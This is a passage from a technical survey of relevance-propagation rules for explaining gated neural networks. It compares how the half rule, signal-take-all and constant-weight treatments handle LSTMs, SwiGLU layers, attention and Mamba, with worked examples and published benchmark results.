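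Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed signal-take-all for these products in their 2017 paper on sentiment analysis. The reasoning follows the original purpose of the gates, which was to control the flow of information without being information themselves. Two years later, Arras and colleagues added an argument based on a Taylor expansion. They approximate the relevance of the product as

$$\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\, \tanh(z_s)\, c ,$$

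where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums behind the gate and the signal and $c$ is a constant. They then find the nearest point at which this function is zero, expand around it, and assign each first-order term to its variable. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function vanishes only where $z_s = 0$, and the nearest such point leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The gate's term is proportional to the change in $z_g$, so the gate receives nothing. The signal's term is $\sigma(z_g)\, z_s\, c$.

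This term equals the full relevance only if the signal is linear. With a hyperbolic tangent and $z_s = 2$, it is about twice the full relevance. Arras and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and note that the expansion is exact if the identity or a ReLU replaces the hyperbolic tangent. The argument also depends on the activation functions of the gate and the signal. If both are sigmoids, the product is never zero, and Arras and colleagues suggest that a different rule may be appropriate.

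Signal-take-all gives a simple result for the memory. If the memory starts at zero, repeating the update from the first step to step $T$ gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \prod_{\tau = t+1}^{T} f_\tau \Big)\, i_t u_t .$$

If the gates are held constant and each candidate depends only on the current input, LRP-0 assigns relevance to each time step in proportion to its term in this sum. If every forget gate is 0.9, a value stored 20 steps earlier keeps 12% of its original size. Its relevance shrinks by the same factor, which correctly reflects how much the network has forgotten.

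The half rule, by contrast, sends half of the old memory's relevance to the forget gate at every step, even if that gate is 1 and the network forgets nothing. After ten steps, less than 0.1% of the relevance is still on the memory path. The rest has gone through the forget gates to their inputs and biases.

### Arithmetic with one memory cell

Arras and colleagues compared the rules against known answers by training small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each step contains one number, and the two relevant numbers appear in a separate input column. Each LSTM has one memory cell, 17 trainable parameters and no bias in its output layer. They trained 50 models for each task and tested each model on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

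A good attribution should give each of the two relevant numbers a score that increases with its value, and give the other numbers zero. The table shows the results for addition, with the last column giving the share of total absolute relevance assigned to the two relevant numbers. Contextual decomposition tracks which part of each activation comes from a chosen input.

| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share on the two numbers |
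|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.92% |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.82% |
| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.68% |
| Half rule | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54.09% |
| Proportional split | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18.14% |
| Proportional split, absolute values | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18.01% |

The proportional split in this experiment uses the weighted sums $z_g$ and $z_s$, not the values of the gate and the signal. These sums can have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which inflates both shares. Using their absolute values prevents this, but the results were just as poor.

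Unlike addition, subtraction requires the network to remember which number came first. The correlations should be close to 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. Only signal-take-all and Gradient×Input achieved this, with Gradient×Input scoring 0.98 and −0.99. Leave-one-out scored 0.99 and −0.69 and placed only 25% of its relevance on the two numbers. The proportional split scored 0.03 and −0.08, and its absolute-value version scored 0.01 and −0.23.

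The failing rules all send relevance into the gates. Conservation does not explain the results, since the half rule and both proportional splits failed despite conserving relevance at a product, and Gradient×Input passed without conserving it. The measures do not depend on the overall scale of the scores, so they could not detect a uniform doubling. The half rule's lower correlation for the first number also fits the loss along the memory path, since that number is further from the end of the sequence.

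Arras and colleagues consider failing such a simple test a bad sign, but they don't claim that passing it makes a method suitable for complex models. They also report that signal-take-all did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, and suggest that the network may then use its gates to store the numbers.

### Film reviews

The second comparison used the LSTM and the 1,849 film-review sentences from the earlier experiment on bias shares. Arras and colleagues again removed up to five words from each sentence, this time deleting them and joining the remaining words.

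In tests that removed the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences, signal-take-all, leave-one-out and contextual decomposition reduced accuracy by about the same amount, and by more than Gradient×Input. The half rule and both proportional splits were almost equivalent to removing words at random. When the least relevant words were removed from misclassified sentences, leave-one-out based on class probabilities did best, followed by a group that included signal-take-all. The other three LRP rules again performed close to random. The ordinary proportional split also needed a stabilizer of 0.2 to be numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

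This is stronger evidence than the arithmetic tasks because the model had learned from real text, although it classified only 46.3% of full sentences correctly into five classes. Arras and colleagues also cite a study by Poerner and colleagues in which LRP and DeepLIFT, both with signal-take-all, performed best on a subject-verb agreement task. Ancona and colleagues also compared attribution methods on LSTMs, but they used the ordinary gradient at products, so Arras and colleagues consider those LRP results inconclusive.

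### When the gate carries the information

Signal-take-all fails in a third experiment, which uses a simple game. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The agent receives its reward at the end. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of events, and used LRP to find which events contributed to it.

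With signal-take-all, the coins received relevance but the moneybag received none, because it affected the prediction only through a gate. The LSTM had learned to store the moneybag event and use it to open the input gate, which let later coins into a counter. The half rule and the proportional split both assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, although a small amount of relevance stayed inside the network. The published results are individual example sequences, so they show that a gate can carry information a user needs, but not how often each rule succeeds.

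This LSTM was one of several that Arras and colleagues designed to be easier to explain. It has no forget or output gates, its candidate values are always positive, and its input gate reads only the outputs of other memory cells. The memory can therefore only grow, and positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. An even simpler version has no gates. These designs avoid some of the problems with gates, but they may need more memory cells to solve the same task, and they cannot help explain an already trained LSTM.

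Researchers still use signal-take-all for recurrent networks. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) apply it to gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, in networks that learn from timed events between people or organizations. In a simulated epidemic, the full chain of infections leading to one person was among the 20 events their method ranked most relevant, while the baseline methods found at most the last few steps. The methods differ mainly in whether they follow relevance through the recurrent memory, so the result doesn't show that signal-take-all is better than the half rule.

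### The SwiGLU feed-forward layer

In most current language models, the feed-forward layer contains a gate. The common SwiGLU version computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}} \big( \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x \big) ,$$

where the two weight matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ read the same vector $x$, and each entry of the product is the activation of one neuron.

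Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that the half rule restores completeness in this layer. They first apply the identity rule to the SiLU, which turns its sigmoid into a constant vector $s$. The neuron activations are then

$$a(x) = s \odot W_{\text{gate}}\, x \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x .$$

Doubling $x$ now multiplies every activation by four, so the layer has degree 2. The product rule confirms this, since multiplying the gradient by $x$ gives one copy of $a(x)$ through $W_{\text{gate}}$ and another through $W_{\text{up}}$. Halving the gradient at the product leaves $a(x)$, and the linear map $W_{\text{down}}$ conserves relevance without further changes.

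Both repairs are necessary. Suppose the weighted sum fed into a neuron's gate is 1 and the up-projection gives 2, so the activation is 0.731 × 2 = 1.46. The table shows the total relevance the neuron passes down when its own relevance is 1.46.

| Treatment | Through the gate | Through the up-projection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| Constant sigmoid only | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
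| Half rule only | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

The proof also requires a layer without biases, which is how Arora and colleagues define theirs. Suppose the weighted sum behind the gate is 3, with 2 from the inputs and 1 from a bias, and the up-projection gives 4. With the constant sigmoid factor set to 1 for simplicity, the activation is 3 × 4 = 12. The half rule assigns 6 to each side, but a third of the gate's 6 goes to the bias, so the inputs receive only 10. The scores sum to the output of the whole model only if the normalization denominators and attention weights are also held constant.

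The proof also requires a baseline of zero, since it multiplies the gradient by the full value of the input. Arora and colleagues, however, also use pairs of sentences and multiply the gradient by the difference between the two activations. In that case, the half rule's attributions do not generally add up to the change in the output. If two factors change from 1 and 1 to 2 and 3, their product rises by 5, but the half rule, with the gradient taken at the new values, gives ½(1 × 3 + 2 × 2) = 3.5.

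The half rule is not the only rule that conserves relevance here either. Treating the whole SiLU output as constant makes the layer linear and also conserves relevance, but sends all of it through $W_{\text{up}}$. Because both projections take the same token's vector as input, the choice of rule initially affects only how relevance is divided among the entries of that vector. It can affect how relevance is divided between tokens only further down, where attention layers have combined information from several tokens.

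### Finding circuits with the half rule

Arora and colleagues use these rules to find circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a particular behaviour. They score each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by relevance patching, which multiplies activations or activation differences by an LRP-style gradient. Then they keep the highest-scoring neurons and replace the activations of the rest with averages.

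On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons selected by relevance patching almost perfectly reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb form. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and relevance patching used one. Circuits made from neuron activations inside the feed-forward layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the layers' outputs.

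In another experiment, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

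Without the half rule, doubling could let too many early-layer neurons pass the 0.5% threshold. These neurons influence the output through many later gates, so their scores would grow relative to those of later neurons.

However, these experiments apply all the rules together, so they don't measure the half rule's own contribution. On a broader benchmark for finding circuits among whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, the advantage over the plain gradient disappeared. Both methods had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the best version of Integrated Gradients. The half rule is nevertheless becoming standard for gated feed-forward layers, and Ernst and colleagues use it in all three of their language models.

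### The gate in Mamba

Each Mamba block multiplies the output of its recurrence by a SiLU gate computed from the block's input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that relevance doubles at this product after they make the recurrence and the SiLU locally linear. They correct the doubling with the half rule, which they implement by adding half of the product to a detached copy of the other half. This keeps the value but halves the gradient.

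They also tested signal-take-all by treating the gate as constant. The table gives the faithfulness measure $\Delta A^F$ (higher is better) for a language model on film reviews (SST-2) and an image classifier on ImageNet.

| Treatment of the gate | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No rule, so relevance doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate treated as constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |

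The half rule beats the constant gate by 25% on the film reviews and 31% on ImageNet. Although the constant gate conserves relevance, it also scores below the version that leaves the doubling in place, which does not conserve it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the half rule because it better preserves the direction of the gradient. At a single product, the half rule only rescales the gradient, whereas the constant gate removes one of the gradient's two parts. They did not test treating the recurrence's output as constant instead of the gate, because that would block the branch that carries information over long distances.

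These results seem to contradict those of Arras and colleagues, who found that the half rule was close to random on an LSTM while signal-take-all was among the best methods. The type of data is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups used film reviews.

### A possible explanation

The networks' gates have different values at zero input. Without a bias, a sigmoid gate is 0.5, so part of its value does not come from the input, while a SiLU gate is zero. This suggests that a sigmoid gate should receive less relevance than a SiLU gate. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a published finding, but Integrated Gradients offers a way to test whether it is plausible.

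Let the signal be linear, and let the gate be a function $G$ of a weighted sum $a$. Along the straight line from a zero input to the actual input, Integrated Gradients gives the signal the fraction

$$\frac{R_s}{R} = \frac{1}{G(a)} \int_0^1 G(t a)\, dt .$$

The fraction is 1 if $G$ is constant, which gives signal-take-all, and one half if $G$ is proportional to $a$, which gives the half rule. For the sigmoid and the SiLU, the fraction falls between or outside these values, depending on $a$.

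| $a$ | Sigmoid gate: signal | Sigmoid gate: gate | SiLU gate: signal | SiLU gate: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 18% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 45% | 55% |
| −1 | 141% | −41% | 63% | 37% |
| −3 | 453% | −353% | 147% | −47% |

For positive $a$, signal-take-all is closer for a sigmoid gate and the half rule is closer for a SiLU gate, consistent with the experiments. Neither rule matches well for strongly negative $a$. A sigmoid gate then reduces the output relative to its half-open state, but neither rule can give the gate negative relevance when the output is positive.

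The moneybag experiment also fits the explanation, although its gate is a sigmoid. Arras and colleagues give the LSTM's input gate a negative bias, typically between −1 and −4. With a bias of −4, the gate is 0.02 at zero input, so almost all of its value when open comes from its inputs. If those inputs contribute +4 and open it to 0.5, the formula assigns 34% of the relevance to the signal and 66% to the gate, and a rule that ignored the gate would miss that larger share.

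The usual treatment of SwiGLU follows the same pattern. The layer multiplies a sigmoid by two linear functions of the input. The identity rule gives the sigmoid no relevance, and the half rule divides the relevance equally between the two linear functions, which are both zero when the input is zero.

But the number of products on a path could alone explain the disagreement, whatever the shape of the gate. In the LSTM, Arras and colleagues applied the half rule to the forget gate at every time step, which removes most of the relevance from the memory path. In Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treated the coefficients of the recurrence as constant and used the half rule only at the gate outside the recurrence. Both groups therefore get good results from a rule that sends no relevance to the quantities that control the memory, and their results conflict only for the other gates.

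Two experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. The first would apply signal-take-all to an LSTM's forget gate and the half rule to its other gates. If the half rule then worked well, repeated halving would be the likely cause of its earlier failure. The second would train a Mamba model with a sigmoid output gate and no gate bias. If the explanation based on zero input is correct, treating the gate as constant should become the better choice in this model.

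## Attention layers

An attention layer also multiplies signals by computed factors. For each token, it takes a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it can attend to, and it computes the weights from the tokens themselves. Unlike the rule for a SwiGLU gate, the rule for attention directly affects how much relevance each token receives.

### A sum with computed weights

The layer uses three learned matrices to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. For a token with query $q$, it computes

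$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} , \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i'} e^{s_{i'}}} , \qquad o = \sum_i p_i v_i ,$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$ and $d$ is the length of a key. The middle step, the softmax, turns the scores $s_i$, known as logits, into positive weights that sum to 1. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

If the weights were constants, $o$ would be a linear function of the values and Gradient×Input would conserve relevance. But doubling every token's vector multiplies the logits by four, which changes the weights. The derivative of $o$ with respect to the logit $s_i$ is $p_i (v_i - o)$. Multiplying this by $s_i$ and adding up over the tokens gives the covariance between logits and values, with $p_i$ as the probability of token $i$. Gradient×Input counts this covariance twice, once through the query and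 once through the keys, because each logit is a product. With $f$ as the network's output, Ali and colleagues derive

$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum R(o) + 2\, \mathrm{Cov}_p(s, v)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial o} .$$

The equation was derived for logits and values with mean zero, but it also holds for other means because a covariance does not depend on them. It does require queries and keys without biases. The extra term is positive if a head gives its highest logits to tokens that raise the output, and negative if it gives them to tokens that lower it. Gradient×Input therefore overstates the relevance of some heads and understates that of others.

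### Constant weights

The repair by Ali and colleagues, known as conservative propagation or CP-LRP, treats each $p_i$ as a constant. The head is then a linear layer whose weights are the attention weights, and LRP-0 applies to every entry $c$ of the output:

$$R(v_{ic}) = \frac{p_i v_{ic}}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'} v_{i'c}}\, R(o_c) .$$

Treating the attention weights as constants conserves relevance exactly and requires only one call to detach them. The queries and keys receive no relevance, just as an LSTM's gates receive none under the signal-take-all rule. Skipping the softmax in the backward pass also saves time. With LayerNorm's denominator also held constant, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on film reviews, compared with 0.017 seconds for Gradient×Input.

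The evidence for the attention rule alone is weak. Across the nine datasets from the section on normalization, holding attention weights constant raised the activation score of Gradient×Input by an average of 0.009, less than a fifth of the gain from the LayerNorm rule. In the pruning test, it made the result slightly worse on three of the datasets.

### Relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that CP-LRP avoids the nonlinear part of attention instead of explaining it. Their method sends relevance through all three steps.

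First, they divide the relevance among the terms $p_i v_{ic}$ in proportion, as LRP-0 does, and apply the half rule to each term:

$$R(v_{ic}) = \frac{p_i v_{ic}}{2\, o_c}\, R(o_c) , \qquad R(p_i) = \sum_c \frac{p_i v_{ic}}{2\, o_c}\, R(o_c) .$$

Next, they approximate the softmax by a straight-line (first-order Taylor) expansion at the current logits, which gives

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_{i'} R(p_{i'}) \Big) .$$

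Finally, the half rule is applied again to divide each logit's relevance between the query and the key. Each division also has a small stabilizer in the denominator, omitted here.

The first and last steps conserve relevance, but the softmax step does not. Softmax turns $N$ zero logits into weights of $1/N$, so part of its output does not come from its input. Achtibat and colleagues treat this part as a hidden bias that keeps its share of the relevance. In fact, their softmax rule is the same as Gradient×Input, so AttnLRP changes only the two products. If $C$ is one copy of the covariance term and $R$ is the relevance that arrives at the head, the inputs receive

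$$\tfrac{1}{2} R + \tfrac{1}{2} C .$$

The hidden bias absorbs the remaining $\tfrac{1}{2}(R - C)$. If all the logits are zero, $C$ is zero, so half of the head's relevance never reaches an input.

Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can produce extremely large relevance scores. Suppose a logit is zero because two entries of the query contribute 1 and −1, and the corresponding attention weight has relevance 0.1. The identity rule, which some earlier LRP variants used here, passes the 0.1 to the logit. The next step multiplies this relevance by each entry's contribution and divides by the logit plus a small stabilizer. Since the logit is zero, a stabilizer of 0.000001 gives the two entries relevance of 100,000 and −100,000. AttnLRP avoids this because it multiplies by the logit, so a logit of zero receives no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues left the earlier variants out of their experiments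 because they were numerically unstable in preliminary tests.

### Two tokens under both rules

Let token 1 have key 1 and value 4, and let token 2 have key 0 and value 0. The query, from token 2, is 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), and $d$ is 1. The logits are 1.10 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. Token 2's value contributes nothing to the sum, but its query directs attention to token 1.

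CP-LRP gives the whole relevance of 3 to the value of token 1. AttnLRP takes three steps:

- The value of token 1 and its attention weight receive 1.5 each.
- The first logit receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41. The second is zero and receives nothing, so the hidden bias absorbs 1.09.
- The query of token 2 and the key of token 1 receive 0.21 each.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
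| Gradient×Input | 3.82 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Setting token 2 to zero makes both weights 0.5 and lowers the output from 3 to 2, an effect CP-LRP cannot show. The same problem can arise when a prompt lists several people's phone numbers and asks for one of them. The name in the question may determine which number the head retrieves, but CP-LRP assigns the name no relevance for this. It also assigns zero relevance to every unit in the query and key layers, whereas AttnLRP can rank them.

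AttnLRP does give token 2 some credit, but the amount depends on the slope of the softmax, so the method can miss a query's effect when that effect is largest. If the query is ten times as large, the head puts almost all its weight on token 1, and the output is nearly 4. Setting token 2 to zero now lowers the output by 2, twice as much as before. But because the softmax is almost flat here, AttnLRP gives token 2 only about 0.0002, and the hidden bias absorbs half of the output.

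### AttnLRP's perturbation tests

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on an image classifier, ViT-B-16, and on Llama 2 7B, which they used to classify film reviews and predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the faithfulness measure $\Delta A^F$ (higher is better).

| Method | ImageNet | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
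| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scores best in all three columns. On images, however, it also uses LRP-γ in the linear layers. Adding LRP-γ to CP-LRP raises its score by 3.53, and AttnLRP scores only 0.13 higher than that. Almost all of the improvement on images therefore comes from the rule for linear layers rather than the treatment of attention.

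AttnLRP beats CP-LRP by 45% on the film reviews and 39% on Wikipedia. Achtibat and colleagues also tested both methods on two models that answered questions from a given passage, checking whether the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. For Flan-T5-XL, it did in 94% of cases with AttnLRP and 91% with CP-LRP. For Mixtral 8x7B, the figures were 96% and 50%. They link the larger gap to Mixtral's gated feed-forward layers and to the softmax that decides which of several feed-forward blocks process each token. The Mixtral result therefore reflects more than the treatment of attention. The same may be true of Llama 2, which also has gated feed-forward layers.

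### One function written in two ways

The half rule also has a weakness that does not appear in a single product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

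Both versions conserve relevance but give different scores for the same function. This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Leave-one-out depends only on the function, so it returns 24 for each input in both versions.

Two other rules avoid the problem in this example. The first treats the expression as one product of three factors and gives each a third of the relevance, so the factors receive 8, 8 and 8. Achtibat and colleagues derive this more general rule, but attention implementations compute one product at a time. The second sends all the relevance to one chosen factor, as CP-LRP does with the values, and gives the same result in either order.

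To test the effect in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from a one-layer attention model. Without it, multiplying the queries by the keys first gives the same output as multiplying the keys by the values first. They built both versions with the same weights and trained them to classify handwritten digits, reaching 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither set of scores predicted the effect of removing a pixel well. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance did not ensure a match with leave-one-out.

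A standard attention layer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering. The experiment shows that the rule depends on how the code groups a product, but it does not show how much this affects ordinary transformers.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues then compared both methods on two versions of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, trained on short film-review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB). For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. The table gives each method's average correlation with these changes. It also gives a deletion measure of the same kind as $\Delta A^F$ (higher is better).

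| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. On IMDB, the two are almost equal, possibly because words in longer texts are more correlated, as You and colleagues suggest. On the deletion measure, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST and CP-LRP does slightly better on IMDB. Leave-one-out itself does worse than both methods on this measure, so agreement with it is not the same as faithfulness. On IMDB, part of this gap may arise because the deletion test removes blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out measures one token at a time.

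Another variant uses CP-LRP's constant attention weights in some layers and AttnLRP in the rest. The table shows the correlation with leave-one-out.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule does most harm in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since using constant weights in only the last six layers gives the full gain. Changing the tenth layer alone raises the correlation to 0.32, the best result for any single layer. On IMDB, the correlation rises most when the early and middle layers are changed, and it falls when only the last two are. The IMDB deletion scores do fit their conclusion, since changing only the last four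 layers gives the full improvement from 6.36 to 6.75.

The softmax rule has been blamed for much of AttnLRP's error, but CP-LRP also differs from AttnLRP in sending all of a head's relevance to the values, whereas AttnLRP sends half. A path through the values of six attention layers therefore keeps 1/64 of the relevance that CP-LRP would give it, while a path along the skip connections loses none. This resembles the repeated halving on the LSTM's memory path. To separate the two explanations, researchers could halve the relevance sent to the values and discard the other half. If the correlation stayed near 0.22, the halving would explain the error, not the softmax rule.

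To compare the scores, You et al. divided each set by its sum, which reverses every sign if the sum is negative. A method that does not conserve relevance can produce a negative sum even when the output is positive, so this step could have lowered its correlation. The researchers acknowledge that masking tokens can produce inputs unlike the training data, and that their results may not carry over to models other than BERT.

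### DAVE and other recent variants

Newer methods for vision transformers have returned to constant attention weights. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as a matrix $L(X)$ that depends on the input and multiplies that same input, plus a bias. The product rule then splits the layer's derivative into two parts:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big) X .$$

The first part describes what the layer does to this input, and the second describes how the matrix $L(X)$ would change with the input. DAVE drops the second part because it can amplify small changes in the image. In an attention layer, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights, so dropping it amounts to CP-LRP. DAVE also holds the LayerNorm denominator constant and applies the identity rule to the GELU.

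The remaining map often shows a grid that follows the image patches. To remove it, Wróbel and colleagues repeat the calculation on 50 copies of the image with added noise and slight transformations, including rotations of up to 20 degrees. They undo each transformation, average the resulting matrices and multiply the average by the original image. The calculation conserves relevance up to the biases, but the averaging does not preserve the sum, because the matrices come from 50 different inputs and their average times the original image need not equal the output.

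They tested how well each method located the labelled object in ImageNet photographs. The table gives each method's grid pointing score in percent. Chefer-LRP is the method by Chefer and colleagues described in the section on skip connections.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
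| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

DAVE leads on all four models. On a second measure, the share of the attribution inside the object's bounding box, it leads on three and trails Chefer-LRP on ViT-B (78.60% against 80.82%). DAVE also kept the class probability highest in deletion tests that removed the least relevant pixels first. But the comparison doesn't separately test constant attention weights without the averaging, so the lead over AttnLRP could come from either step. The localization scores are also valid only if the classifier relies on the object and not on its background.

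*Playing the Network Backward* tests the attention step more directly. Its method also holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance only through the values. On ViT-B/16, replacing this step with the full gradient through the attention block lowered the localization score from 0.711 to 0.624. The full gradient doubles relevance at both products, an error that AttnLRP corrects, so this result is stronger evidence against Gradient×Input than against AttnLRP.

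## Selective state-space models

Attention compares each token with every token it can attend to, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. State-space models avoid this quadratic growth by updating a fixed-size memory once per token, as an LSTM does. In Mamba, the best-known selective state-space model, the coefficients of the update depend on the current input. This dependence breaks conservation for Gradient×Input, and holding the coefficients constant restores it.

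### The recurrence and the Mamba block

For one channel (one entry of the token vectors), the recurrence is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t , \qquad y_t = C_t h_t , \qquad h_0 = 0 .$$

The input $x_t$ and output $y_t$ are single numbers, and the memory $h_t$ is a short vector. $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, $B_t$ how the input enters the memory, and $C_t$ how the memory determines the output.

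Earlier state-space layers such as S4 use the same three coefficients at every step. They are linear in the input, so Gradient×Input conserves relevance. Mamba instead computes the coefficients from the vector $u_t$, which contains the current values of all channels:

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(W_\Delta u_t + b_\Delta) , \quad A_t = e^{\Delta_t A} , \quad B_t = \Delta_t W_B u_t , \quad C_t = W_C u_t .$$

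The matrix $A$ has no subscript because it is a learned constant. It is diagonal with negative entries, so each memory entry is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step. A larger step size $\Delta_t$ erases more of the old memory and gives the current input more weight. For an entry of $A$ equal to −1, the factor equals the sigmoid $\sigma(-z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the value inside the softplus, so it works like an LSTM's forget gate.

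A Mamba block sends its input along two branches. One applies a linear projection, a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it, a SiLU and then the recurrence. The other applies a linear projection and a SiLU to produce a gate. The block multiplies the two results, applies a final linear projection and adds its input through a skip connection.

### Where conservation fails

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive the violation one time step at a time. To simplify the proof, they store a copy of $x_t$ in the memory, which makes $C_t$ a function of $h_t$ without changing the output. The pair $(x_t, h_{t-1})$ then determines the pair $(h_t, y_{t-1})$, and without selectivity both pairs would have the same total relevance.

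Both $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ affect the network's output $f$ directly and through the coefficients $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_{t-1}$. For either of them, let $E(v)$ be the part of its Gradient×Input score that comes through the coefficients. It equals $v$ times the sum of $(\partial f / \partial \theta)(\partial \theta / \partial v)$ over the coefficients $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

$$R(x_t) = B_t x_t\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_t} + E(x_t) ,$$

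$$R(h_{t-1}) = A_t h_{t-1}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_t} + C_{t-1} h_{t-1}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_{t-1}} + E(h_{t-1}) .$$

Since $B_t x_t$ and $A_t h_{t-1}$ add up to $h_t$, and $C_{t-1} h_{t-1}$ is $y_{t-1}$, the sum of the two lines is

$$R(x_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The term $\varepsilon_t = E(x_t) + E(h_{t-1})$ measures the effect of the inputs through the coefficients, and it is usually not zero.

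For example, let $A_t = 0.5$, $B_t = x_t$ and $C_t = 1$, with inputs $x = (2, 1)$. The memory is 4 after the first step and 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 after the second, so the final output is 3. As a function of the inputs, the output is $0.5\,x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which has degree 2. Gradient×Input therefore gives scores of 4 and 2, which sum to 6, twice the output. The excess of 3 consists of $\varepsilon_1 = 2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1$.

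In Mamba, $C_t$ also depends on the input. If the step sizes were constant, doubling the input would double $B_t$, $C_t$ and $x_t$, so the recurrence would have degree 3 and Gradient×Input would return three times its output. The step sizes add an error with no fixed ratio to the output. For a memory entry that shrinks by $e^{\Delta_k a}$ at step $k$, where $a$ is its entry in $A$, token $k$ receives the extra score

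$$a\, \frac{\partial \Delta_k}{\partial x_k}\, x_k\, P_k ,$$

where $P_k$ is the part of the output that comes from memory older than token $k$. In a long text, a token can receive a large score this way merely because important information was in memory when the model read it.

### Constant coefficients

The repair is to treat all three coefficients as constants in the backward pass, written here with square brackets:

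$$h_t = [A_t]\, h_{t-1} + [B_t]\, x_t , \qquad y_t = [C_t]\, h_t .$$

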